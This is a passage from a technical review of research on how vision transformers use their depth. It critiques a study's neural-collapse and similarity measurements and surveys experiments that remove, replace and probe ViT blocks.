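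### Geometry and accuracy

Krishna Kumar opens the study by observing that deeper ViTs often perform worse than shallower ones, but in the study's own measurements, final probe accuracy rises with size. ViT-L leads ViT-B by only 1.3 points, despite having 3.6 times as many parameters. The lead is also somewhat uncertain because, with 5,000 test images, its standard error is about 0.7 points if we treat the two results as independent (our calculation). Comparing the models image by image would give a more precise estimate.

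The case for ViT-B depends on the geometry of the classes. The study reports four neural-collapse scores for the last block, and it reports two of them twice with different values:

| Score | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC1, lower is better | 0.546 | 0.510 | 0.468 | L |
| NC2 in the table of collapse scores, lower is better | 3.420 | 1.679 | 4.173 | B |
| NC2 in the table of attention results | 0.564 | 0.486 | 0.541 | B |
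| NC3, higher is better | 0.775 | 0.679 | 0.820 | L |
| NC4 in the table of collapse scores, higher is better | 0.117 | 0.195 | 0.182 | B |
| NC4 in the table of attention results | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.876 | L |

NC2 is the only score on which ViT-B does best in both tables. The size of ViT-B's advantage over ViT-L is unclear, because ViT-L's value is 2.5 times as high in one table and only 11% higher in the other. The model with the worst geometry is also different in each table, ViT-L in one and ViT-S in the other.

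Token width also complicates the comparison. For 1,000 classes, the ideal arrangement behind NC2 needs 999 dimensions. Only ViT-L, whose tokens have 1,024 dimensions, can reach it, so the best possible NC2 score depends on the model's size.

The effect of model size on this measure depends on the formula, which Krishna Kumar does not give. A common version takes the matrix of dot products between the centred class means and the same matrix for the ideal arrangement, scales both to length 1 and measures the distance between them. By our calculations, with 1,000 classes this distance is at least 0.87 in ViT-S and 0.50 in ViT-B, and at most 1.41 in any model. All three values in one of the study's tables are above the maximum, and the values for ViT-S and ViT-B in the other are below their minimums. The study must have used another formula or fewer classes, and without knowing which, we can't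 tell how much of the difference between sizes comes from width.

Even a reliable advantage in NC2 would not make ViT-B the better model, because ViT-L has a more regular arrangement by NC1 and NC3 and classifies at least as well. Calling ViT-L's representations inferior would require evidence that a lower NC2 has some practical benefit, such as better results on new tasks, which the study does not test.

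### What else differs between the three models

The study covers three checkpoints with only two different depths. No pair of them differs in depth alone, as the standard configurations in *How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) show:

| Model | Blocks | Width | Attention heads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 12 | 384 | 6 | 22 million |
| ViT-B | 12 | 768 | 12 | 86 million |
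| ViT-L | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 307 million |

This is typical of standard ViTs, which scale width and depth together, as *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) points out. The parameter count is proportional to depth and to the square of width. From ViT-B to ViT-L, the added depth doubles the count and the added width multiplies it by another 1.8 (our calculation), so width contributes nearly as much to the increase as depth does.

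Training data can matter more than either. Raghu and colleagues trained linear probes on ViT-L/16 and the larger ViT-H/14 after pretraining them on either ImageNet or JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. In the middle layers, the models pretrained on JFT-300M scored about 30 points higher than models of the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet. By comparison, the largest gap between ViT-B and ViT-L at any of the equal fractions in the table above is 8 points. Raghu and colleagues also found that larger models need more data before their higher layers learn representations like those they learn from the full dataset.

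Even with the same data, a fair training recipe for all model sizes is hard to define. Steiner and colleagues trained ViTs with 28 combinations of data augmentation, regularisation and weight decay. With 30 epochs of training on ImageNet-21k, augmentation and regularisation harmed all but the largest models. With 300 epochs, they helped more of the models but still harmed the smaller ones. The most accurate public checkpoints of each size therefore often come from different recipes.

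Stochastic depth, one of the regularisation methods, skips layers at random during training. It seems likely to affect how a model distributes computation across its layers, because the model has to work with some of them missing. If only one of two checkpoints was trained with it, readers could easily mistake this effect for an effect of size.

Public checkpoints may also have been trained in stages by different people. Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_base_patch16_224.augreg2_in21k_ft_in1k* describes a ViT-B/16 that Ross Wightman fine-tuned again on ImageNet, with additional augmentation and regularisation, after other researchers had pretrained it. We don't know whether Krishna Kumar used this model, but a study comparing it with an ordinary ViT-L would be comparing fine-tuning recipes as well as sizes.

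Krishna Kumar acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, that the study covers only pretrained ViTs on ImageNet classification, and that its preferred range for the Scrambling Index is an empirical observation that depends on the chosen measures. The stated limits don't mention that the models differ in width as well as depth, or that the study uses only one checkpoint per size. Krishna Kumar's follow-up on sharing weights between blocks doesn't fill this gap, since it trains only ViT-B/16 under one recipe and leaves other model sizes to future work.

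### Designs that isolate depth

Isolating the effect of depth requires models that differ only in depth. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compared the accuracy of ViTs with 6 to 48 layers at fixed width and, in a separate series, of 12-layer ViTs with different widths. In the depth series, ImageNet accuracy rose from 37.5% with 6 layers to 55.7% with 24 and 61.8% with 48. The gain per added layer shrank, but going from 24 to 48 layers still added 6 points.

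In the two series, the 48-layer model and a much wider 12-layer model need about the same computation, 4.4 billion operations per image. The deep model is more accurate (61.8% against 58.3%) but slower, taking 0.64 milliseconds per image against 0.35. Which one uses its resources better therefore depends on whether one counts operations or time.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found something similar when they varied the shape of an 8-layer ViT. Increasing the depth brought the largest improvements and increasing the width the smallest. The gains from depth were visible up to 64 layers but diminished after 16.

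These results make it unlikely that 24 blocks are generally too many for a ViT, though they do not exclude it for a particular training recipe. Fahim and Karim (2026, *The Depth Delusion*) did find a point beyond which more depth hurts language models. They trained 30 architectures, and a 64-layer model with 6.4 billion parameters predicted text worse than a 32-layer model with 6.9 billion, by 0.12 nats (a unit of prediction error). However, the deeper model had to be narrower to have a similar number of parameters, whereas ViT-L is both deeper and wider than ViT-B.

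A deeper model has both more processing steps and more blocks with their own weights. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) separates the two by applying the same block repeatedly. At the same width, accuracy was 68.1% with one block repeated 12 times and 78.2% with 12 different blocks. Repeating the single block more than 12 times helped little, whereas making it wider consistently helped. A 24-block model could therefore benefit from having more distinct blocks even if it gained nothing from the additional steps.

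A suitable experiment on similarity profiles would keep the width at 768 and train models with, for example, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 36 blocks on the same data, with several runs at each depth. Because the best regularisation depends on model size, the experiment would ideally include one set of models trained with identical settings and another with regularisation tuned separately, and with equal effort, at each depth. A second series with 12 blocks and widths of 384, 768 and 1,024 would show the effect of width.

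Such a series could show whether extra depth stretches the computation or simply extends it. Suppose the 12-block model passes 60% probe accuracy after 9 blocks. If depth stretches the computation, the 24-block model should pass 60% after about 18 blocks, and its centred curve should start rising from its floor at about the same fraction of depth as the 12-block model's. If the additional blocks continue from where the shorter model ends, both events should happen at the same block number in both models. Neither result would show that the extra blocks are wasted unless accuracy also levelled off or fell as depth increased at fixed width, including on tasks other than ImageNet classification.

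## Testing whether the phases match what the layers do

A similarity profile describes the activations of one unmodified model, but the claim that a model uses its depth is about what would happen if some of its blocks were removed, repeated or replaced. Testing that claim requires making such a change and measuring the result.

*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) studies transformers that reconstruct 3D geometry from several views of a scene. It defines redundancy by how much the accuracy of the geometric predictions falls "under a specified evaluation setting" when a run of consecutive blocks is bypassed. The setting matters because a block can be dispensable for one task and essential for another.

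Different ways of changing a block also test different things. Deleting the block shows whether the model, as trained, depends on it. Replacing it with a copy of another block shows whether the model needs separate weights at that depth. Fitting a simpler replacement shows whether the model needs a full block's computation there. A model may well fail without a block but still work with a copy of the neighbouring one in its place.

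### Cutting a network into phases

Jacobs and colleagues looked for groups of similar layers by computing the cosine similarity between each token's representations at every pair of layers.

To locate the boundaries, they wrote an algorithm that splits the layers into k consecutive runs. It scores a run of n layers by its average similarity,

score = (sum of S_pq over all layers p and q in the run)/n²

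where S_pq is the similarity between layers p and q, and it picks the split with the highest total score. For a base-sized DINOv2, it gives these phases:

| Number of phases (k) | Blocks in each phase |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0–6, 7–11 |
| 3 | 0–6, 7–9, 10–11 |
| 4 | 0–3, 4–6, 7–9, 10–11 |

The researcher chooses the number of phases, k, so the algorithm returns three phases when k is 3, even for a network whose tokens change at a steady rate from the first block to the last. The boundaries therefore need separate evidence.

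These phases also differ from the early drop, flat middle and late rise. None of the splits separates block 0 from the blocks after it. The last phase, blocks 10 and 11, coincides with the steepest part of the late rise in raw similarity in Krishna Kumar's ViT-B, but that is a different checkpoint, trained differently, so the overlap is only weak evidence of a match.

### Rebuilding the model from two or three blocks

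Jacobs and colleagues trained substitutes with one block per phase, and each block runs as many times as its phase has layers. Each substitute had to reproduce the original model's tokens after every layer, which rules out a solution that makes all the changes in one step and then leaves the tokens as they are.

Errors accumulate when a block runs on its own output. A three-block substitute trained only to predict each layer's output from the correct output of the previous layer reached 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Training it on its own outputs raised this to 72.7%, and further changes brought it to 83.0%. One of these changes, which added 2.5 points, gives each block the number of the layer it is imitating so that it can rescale its updates and output for that layer. The repeated steps are therefore close variants of one operation.

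| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation overlap | Depth estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Substitute, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Substitute, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B (the original) | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Three blocks recover 98% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, but only 91% of its segmentation score (our calculation). Even the four-block substitute is worse than the small DINOv2 at segmentation and at estimating distance from the camera, although it needs as much computation as the base model.

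The gap may come from how each task uses the tokens. The ImageNet classifier takes the [CLS] token and the average of the patch tokens as input, so errors that differ from patch to patch partly cancel. The segmentation classifier takes each patch token separately. The substitutes seem to reproduce what the patches have in common better than how they differ. Testing only on ImageNet would therefore suggest that three distinct blocks are nearly enough.

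### Do the boundaries matter?

Jacobs and colleagues compared the algorithm's boundaries with random ones. For a ViT-B that scores 90.7% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they trained substitutes using ten random splits of the layers into consecutive runs. The algorithm's split often did better than the random ones by more than one standard deviation, so the position of the boundaries has some effect on how well the substitute works.

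They also replaced one, two or three layers of DINOv2 ViT-B with copies of its other layers. Accuracy stayed high when the copy came from the same phase but fell sharply when it came from a different one. Unlike the substitutes, this test involves no new training, so it is direct evidence that the layers within a phase do interchangeable work.

However, distance could account for part of the result. With the three-phase split, two different layers are on average 2.4 positions apart if they are in the same phase and 5.5 if they are in different phases (our calculation). Neighbouring layers may be interchangeable simply because tokens change gradually. A fairer test would compare swaps over equal distances, for example replacing block 6 with a copy of block 5 in one run and with a copy of block 7 in another. If the boundary between blocks 6 and 7 is real, the swap with block 7 should do much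 more damage.

### Phases before and during training

Untrained networks were even easier to imitate than trained ones, which makes sense because a network with random weights has no learned computation that the substitute could fail to reproduce. Accurate imitation of the tokens is therefore not enough to show that training produced a reusable operation. The ImageNet scores are better evidence, since an untrained network would not reach them.

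Removing the skip connections from an untrained ViT made it only slightly harder to imitate, although they carry each token forward largely unchanged and so would be expected to make imitation easier. This may be because attention without skip connections quickly makes all tokens alike, which would also leave little to reproduce. Jacobs and colleagues did not test this explanation.

To follow the change during training, they let a ViT overfit on CIFAR-100 and trained three-block substitutes for a series of its checkpoints. The substitutes stayed accurate until the ViT began to overfit, after about 10,000 steps. Substitutes for later checkpoints reproduced the [CLS] token less well and classified images less accurately. A model can apparently lose its repeated structure late in training, while its accuracy on the training images is still rising.

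High similarity between layers can also result from regularisation. In another series of experiments, Jacobs and colleagues trained ViTs from scratch with different rates of stochastic depth, which regularises a model by skipping layers at random during training. Higher rates made the layers more alike, the substitutes more faithful and both models more accurate, up to the rates at which training became erratic. Training with missing layers favours models whose neighbouring layers are interchangeable.

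Nobody seems to have run a comparable series for centred similarity within layers. It would take little effort, because it requires only the saved checkpoints, including one from before training starts.

### Patch tokens that turn together

Jacobs and colleagues also studied how tokens move from layer to layer in the 40-block DINOv2-Giant. Let Δᵢ be the change in direction of patch token i between two layers, and Δ̄ the average change over all N patches. They define coherence as

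κ = average over patches of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

The directions in which the patches turn become sharply more similar in the late layers. The changes also occupy fewer dimensions, about six in the final phase. Unlike the patches, the [CLS] token makes its sharpest turns near the end.

When raw similarity rises, we expect the tokens' turns to be aligned. Suppose every patch token lies at 60 degrees to the image mean, which gives a raw similarity of about 0.25, and each turns slightly towards that mean. The coherence of these turns is then 0.87 (our calculation). The late coherence is therefore largely another measure of the late rise in similarity, not independent confirmation.

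Like the raw curve, it also can't distinguish a growing image mean from shrinking differences between patches.

The last blocks of this model change [CLS] distinctively while changing the patch tokens in similar ways, so a flat or uniform pattern among the patches would be weak evidence that those blocks are idle.

### Token redundancy in three stages

Jeddi and colleagues divide the layers of ViTs into three stages that they call aligner, explorer and aggregator. They base the division mainly on the similarity of attention keys. If k̄ᵢ is the key of token i averaged over attention heads, their measure is

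S = (1/N²) × sum over all i and j of cos(k̄ᵢ, k̄ⱼ)

This is high in the early layers, low in the middle and high again at the end. But Krishna Kumar's centred curve is near its floor from the first blocks onwards, so the two accounts seem to contradict each other about the start of the network.

Comparing the uncentred keys with Krishna Kumar's raw curves instead probably removes most of the contradiction. The curves for ViT-S and ViT-B are also high after block 0, lower in the middle and high at the end. The ViT-L curve has no early peak, so only the two smaller models match.

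Keys also contain offsets that all tokens share, which can raise key similarity further. These offsets come from the layer normalisation before attention and, in most ViTs, from the key projection.

The keys are also offset from the token similarity by one block. Each block computes its keys from the tokens that enter it, so the keys in block 1 correspond to the token similarity after block 0. Centring each image's keys and replotting the curve would show how much of the early stage is due to shared components.

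To test whether tokens with similar keys are redundant, Jeddi and colleagues removed 40% of the tokens at a single layer in four models. They chose the tokens by attention from [CLS], by key similarity or at random, and also tried merging similar tokens instead of dropping them. In the early layers, dropping the tokens with the most similar keys reduced accuracy the least. In the middle and late layers, all the methods did about equally well. They attribute this to attention having already spread each token's information over many others.

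In a second experiment, they removed tokens at every layer up to a chosen depth, and accuracy fell faster as that depth increased. This is weaker evidence that tokens matter more in late layers, because the deeper runs also removed more tokens in total.

Their pruning method, SAINT, uses the early redundancy. It splits the tokens into two sets and, for each token in one set, counts the tokens in the other with a key similarity of at least 0.75. A token with five or more such matches counts as highly redundant, and the average number of highly redundant tokens per image determines how many tokens SAINT drops. Applying SAINT to the first half of a ViT-L pretrained as a masked autoencoder raised the speed from 116 to 239 images per second and lowered accuracy from 85.96% to 84.74%.

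High key similarity early in the network is therefore a useful sign that some tokens there are redundant, but it is not evidence that the early blocks are redundant, because they still process all the tokens that remain.

### Removing and replacing blocks

Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024), in *TOAST*, replaced single blocks of small and base-sized ViTs with a linear map fitted on 500 images. Which blocks they could replace cheaply depended on how the model had been trained:

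| Family | Costliest blocks to replace | Cheapest blocks to replace |
|---|---|---|
| ViT (supervised) | First and last | Middle |
| DeiT (supervised, different recipe) | First | Last |
| DINOv2 (trained without labels) | Last | Early to middle |

In the small DeiT, replacing block 1 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 11.5 points, while replacing block 11 lowered it by only 0.07 points, from 73.85% to 73.78%. In the small DINOv2, replacing block 11 lowered accuracy by 17 points. Each model's pattern of accuracy drops was nearly the same on CIFAR-100 as on ImageNet, so it seems to be a stable property of the trained weights.

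The three families have almost the same architecture, with 12 blocks at these sizes. If all of them go through the same three phases of centred similarity, as Krishna Kumar's account suggests, we can't use those phases to predict which blocks a model can do without. Cannistraci and colleagues likewise conclude that no position is safe to skip in every model. The two kinds of redundancy also differ within DeiT, where key similarity is high in the early layers but the early blocks are the hardest to replace.

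Larger models lost less accuracy from the replacement. Excluding one outlier, the largest drop on ImageNet was 9.2 points among the base models and 17.0 among the small ones. Both sizes have 12 blocks, so extra depth can't explain the difference.

Plain deletion gives a similarly mixed picture. Viespoli and Nanni removed the blocks that changed their tokens' directions least, trained a new linear classifier for each of 12 smaller datasets and averaged the accuracies:

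| Model | Blocks | Intact | 4 blocks removed | 8 blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 79.3% | 77.3% | 65.6% |
| DINOv3-Large | 24 | 84.9% | 77.2% | 57.1% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | 82.0% | 82.1% | 82.0% |

DINOv3-Large has 24 blocks, twice as many as ViT-Base, yet its performance drops more when the same number of blocks is removed. Greater depth therefore does not by itself make a ViT wasteful. Viespoli and Nanni suspect that DINOv3-Large has little spare capacity because it was trained to imitate a much larger model. They treat this as a hypothesis, since their study includes only one such model.

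After losing four blocks, ViT-Base dropped to 3.3% accuracy with its original ImageNet classifier. With new classifiers trained on the smaller datasets, it lost only two points on average. Those datasets are easier, with at most 44 classes, but much of the collapse probably came from the original classifier receiving tokens unlike those it was trained on. Deleting a block without any retraining can therefore exaggerate how much information it contributes.

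This test needs a control that removes blocks at random. On five of the datasets, removing four blocks from ViT-Base lowered performance by 4.2 points when Viespoli and Nanni chose them by similarity and by 13.3 points when they chose them at random. For DINOv2-Giant, the two methods did not differ significantly. Every block of that model leaves its tokens pointing in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of at least 0.93, so similarity barely distinguishes the blocks. The model's redundancy seems to be spread over many blocks instead of concentrated in a few idle ones.

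In their tests, DINOv2-Giant kept 98.4% of its ImageNet accuracy without ten whole blocks, but only 83.7% without ten attention steps and 89.5% without ten feed-forward steps. There is no clear explanation for this. The two halves of a block may depend on each other, so that removing one leaves the other with unfamiliar input. The three rankings may also have led to removals at different depths, which would make the results harder to compare.

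### When every block looks dispensable

Deleting one block at a time can also underestimate what the blocks contribute together. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, study a simplified transformer in which each of L layers makes its own prediction and the model outputs their average. Let A be the average squared error of a single layer, and C the average product of the errors of two different layers. Expanding the square of the averaged error gives L terms of the first kind and L(L − 1) of the second, divided by L², so

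error = C + (A − C)/L

The layers all do the same job, but their individual errors partly cancel. With A = 1 and C = 0.4, the error is 0.450 for 12 layers and 0.425 for 24 (our calculations). Deleting any one of the 24 layers raises the error by only 0.001, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that each is dispensable. Deleting 12 together, however, raises the error by 0.025.

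Real ViTs are more complicated than this model, because each block works on the output of the previous ones. Still, the model shows that layers can be similar without being wasted. It is also a reason to test removing groups of blocks as well as single ones.

### The best layer depends on the task

Most of these experiments measure classification. A late block that contributes little to classification may still be needed for other tasks, and some late blocks that matter for classification contribute little to other tasks.

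Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, connected each of the 24 blocks of a large CLIP image encoder in turn to a small language model, and trained the combination to answer questions about images. Some of their scores are:

| Benchmark | Best of blocks 12–19 | Second-to-last block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in images) | 32.1 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
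| OCRBench (text in images) | 211 | 233 | 197 |
| CVBench (spatial relations and depth) | 47.3 | 44.3 | 46.7 |
| RefCOCO (locating a described object) | 18.5 | 17.1 | 17.1 |

The second-to-last block does better than the last one at reading text, and middle blocks do best on the two more spatial tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the last block's weakness to CLIP's training. This is consistent with CLIP's loss, which depends on [CLS] and so doesn't directly train the patch tokens that leave the last block, the ones the language model receives.

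Gaps of one or two points between blocks in the table could be noise, unless they persist over repeated runs. On MMBench, another of the paper's benchmarks, blocks 19, 20 and 21 scored 26.0, 1.0 and 23.3. Nothing about the image encoder makes such a dip at block 20 likely, so it probably reflects a training run that went badly.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran a broader study, with 15 vision models and 18 classification datasets. They trained linear probes on the averaged patch tokens at several points inside every block. The best result came most often from the last block. But when they trained the probe on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on corrupted ones, the best result came from earlier in the network as the corruption became stronger. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer,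 module by module*, had already named the difference between the pretraining data and the new task's data as the main reason deeper layers do worse in ViTs.

The choice of block mattered less than the choice of location within it. Probing the best block's output captured 32% of the possible gain over probing the last block's output, while probing the hidden units in the last block's feed-forward network captured 42%. There are usually four times as many hidden units as entries in a token, so part of their advantage may come from giving the probe more features. The possible gain is an upper limit because it assumes the best location is chosen using the test results.

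The training objective also affects what late layers retain. Mahaut and Baroni found that late layers still grouped images by colour, edges and texture in DINOv2, but no longer did in the supervised ViT they studied. The best depth for a task that depends on these properties would therefore differ between the two models.

A layer's usefulness can even depend on which other layers it is combined with. Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, trained small ViTs to predict the tokens of hidden patches, taking the targets from one layer of a slowly updated copy of the model. The sixth layer was the worst source of targets on its own but the best in combination with the last layer.

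### An order for the tests

These results suggest testing a claim about depth with the least demanding measurement first and the most demanding last. Each step supports a stronger conclusion than the one before it.

| Step | What to do | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Profile | Plot raw and centred similarity, and the squared lengths of the image mean and the centred tokens | How the shared part and the differences between patches change with depth in this checkpoint |
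| 2. Norm check | Repeat step 1 without the high-norm tokens | Whether the change involves most patches or a few outliers |
| 3. Baselines | Repeat step 1 on an untrained copy and on other training runs | Whether training produces the pattern, and whether it is typical of the recipe |
| 4. Layer comparison | Compare each token before and after every block | How much each block turns its tokens |
| 5. Probes | Train probes on [CLS] and on patch tokens for several tasks | Which information becomes easier or harder to extract at each block |
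| 6. Intervention | Delete, swap or replace blocks, singly and in groups | Which blocks this trained model depends on, and for which tasks |
| 7. Retraining | Train models of the same width with fewer blocks | Whether the additional depth was worth having |

As a control, *From Edges to Depth* (2026) also trains each of its probes on a ViT-B/16 with random weights. Anything a probe recovers from this untrained model comes from the images or the position embeddings, so only the improvement over this baseline is due to the ViT's training.

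Experiments that remove or swap blocks need several controls. Removing the same number of blocks at random shows whether the choice of blocks matters. Comparing swaps within a phase to swaps of the same distance across a boundary distinguishes a phase boundary from gradual change. Testing with both the original classifier and a newly trained one helps to distinguish lost information from a mismatch between the altered features and the original classifier. At least one task should use individual patch tokens, as segmentation does, because classification can hide damage to them.

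The evidence for Krishna Kumar's claim that ViT-L gains little from about ten additional blocks so far stops at step 5. Step 6 could be done on a single GPU. ViT-L has 15 runs of ten consecutive blocks. One could delete each run in turn, or replace it with a fitted linear map, and train a new probe on the output of the remaining 14 blocks. If one of these shortened models matched ViT-B's 84.2% on ImageNet and kept its segmentation score, that would directly support the claim. If all 15 fell far short, that would show that ViT-L as trained depends on the removed blocks, though a 14-block model of the same width might still do as well when trained from scratch.
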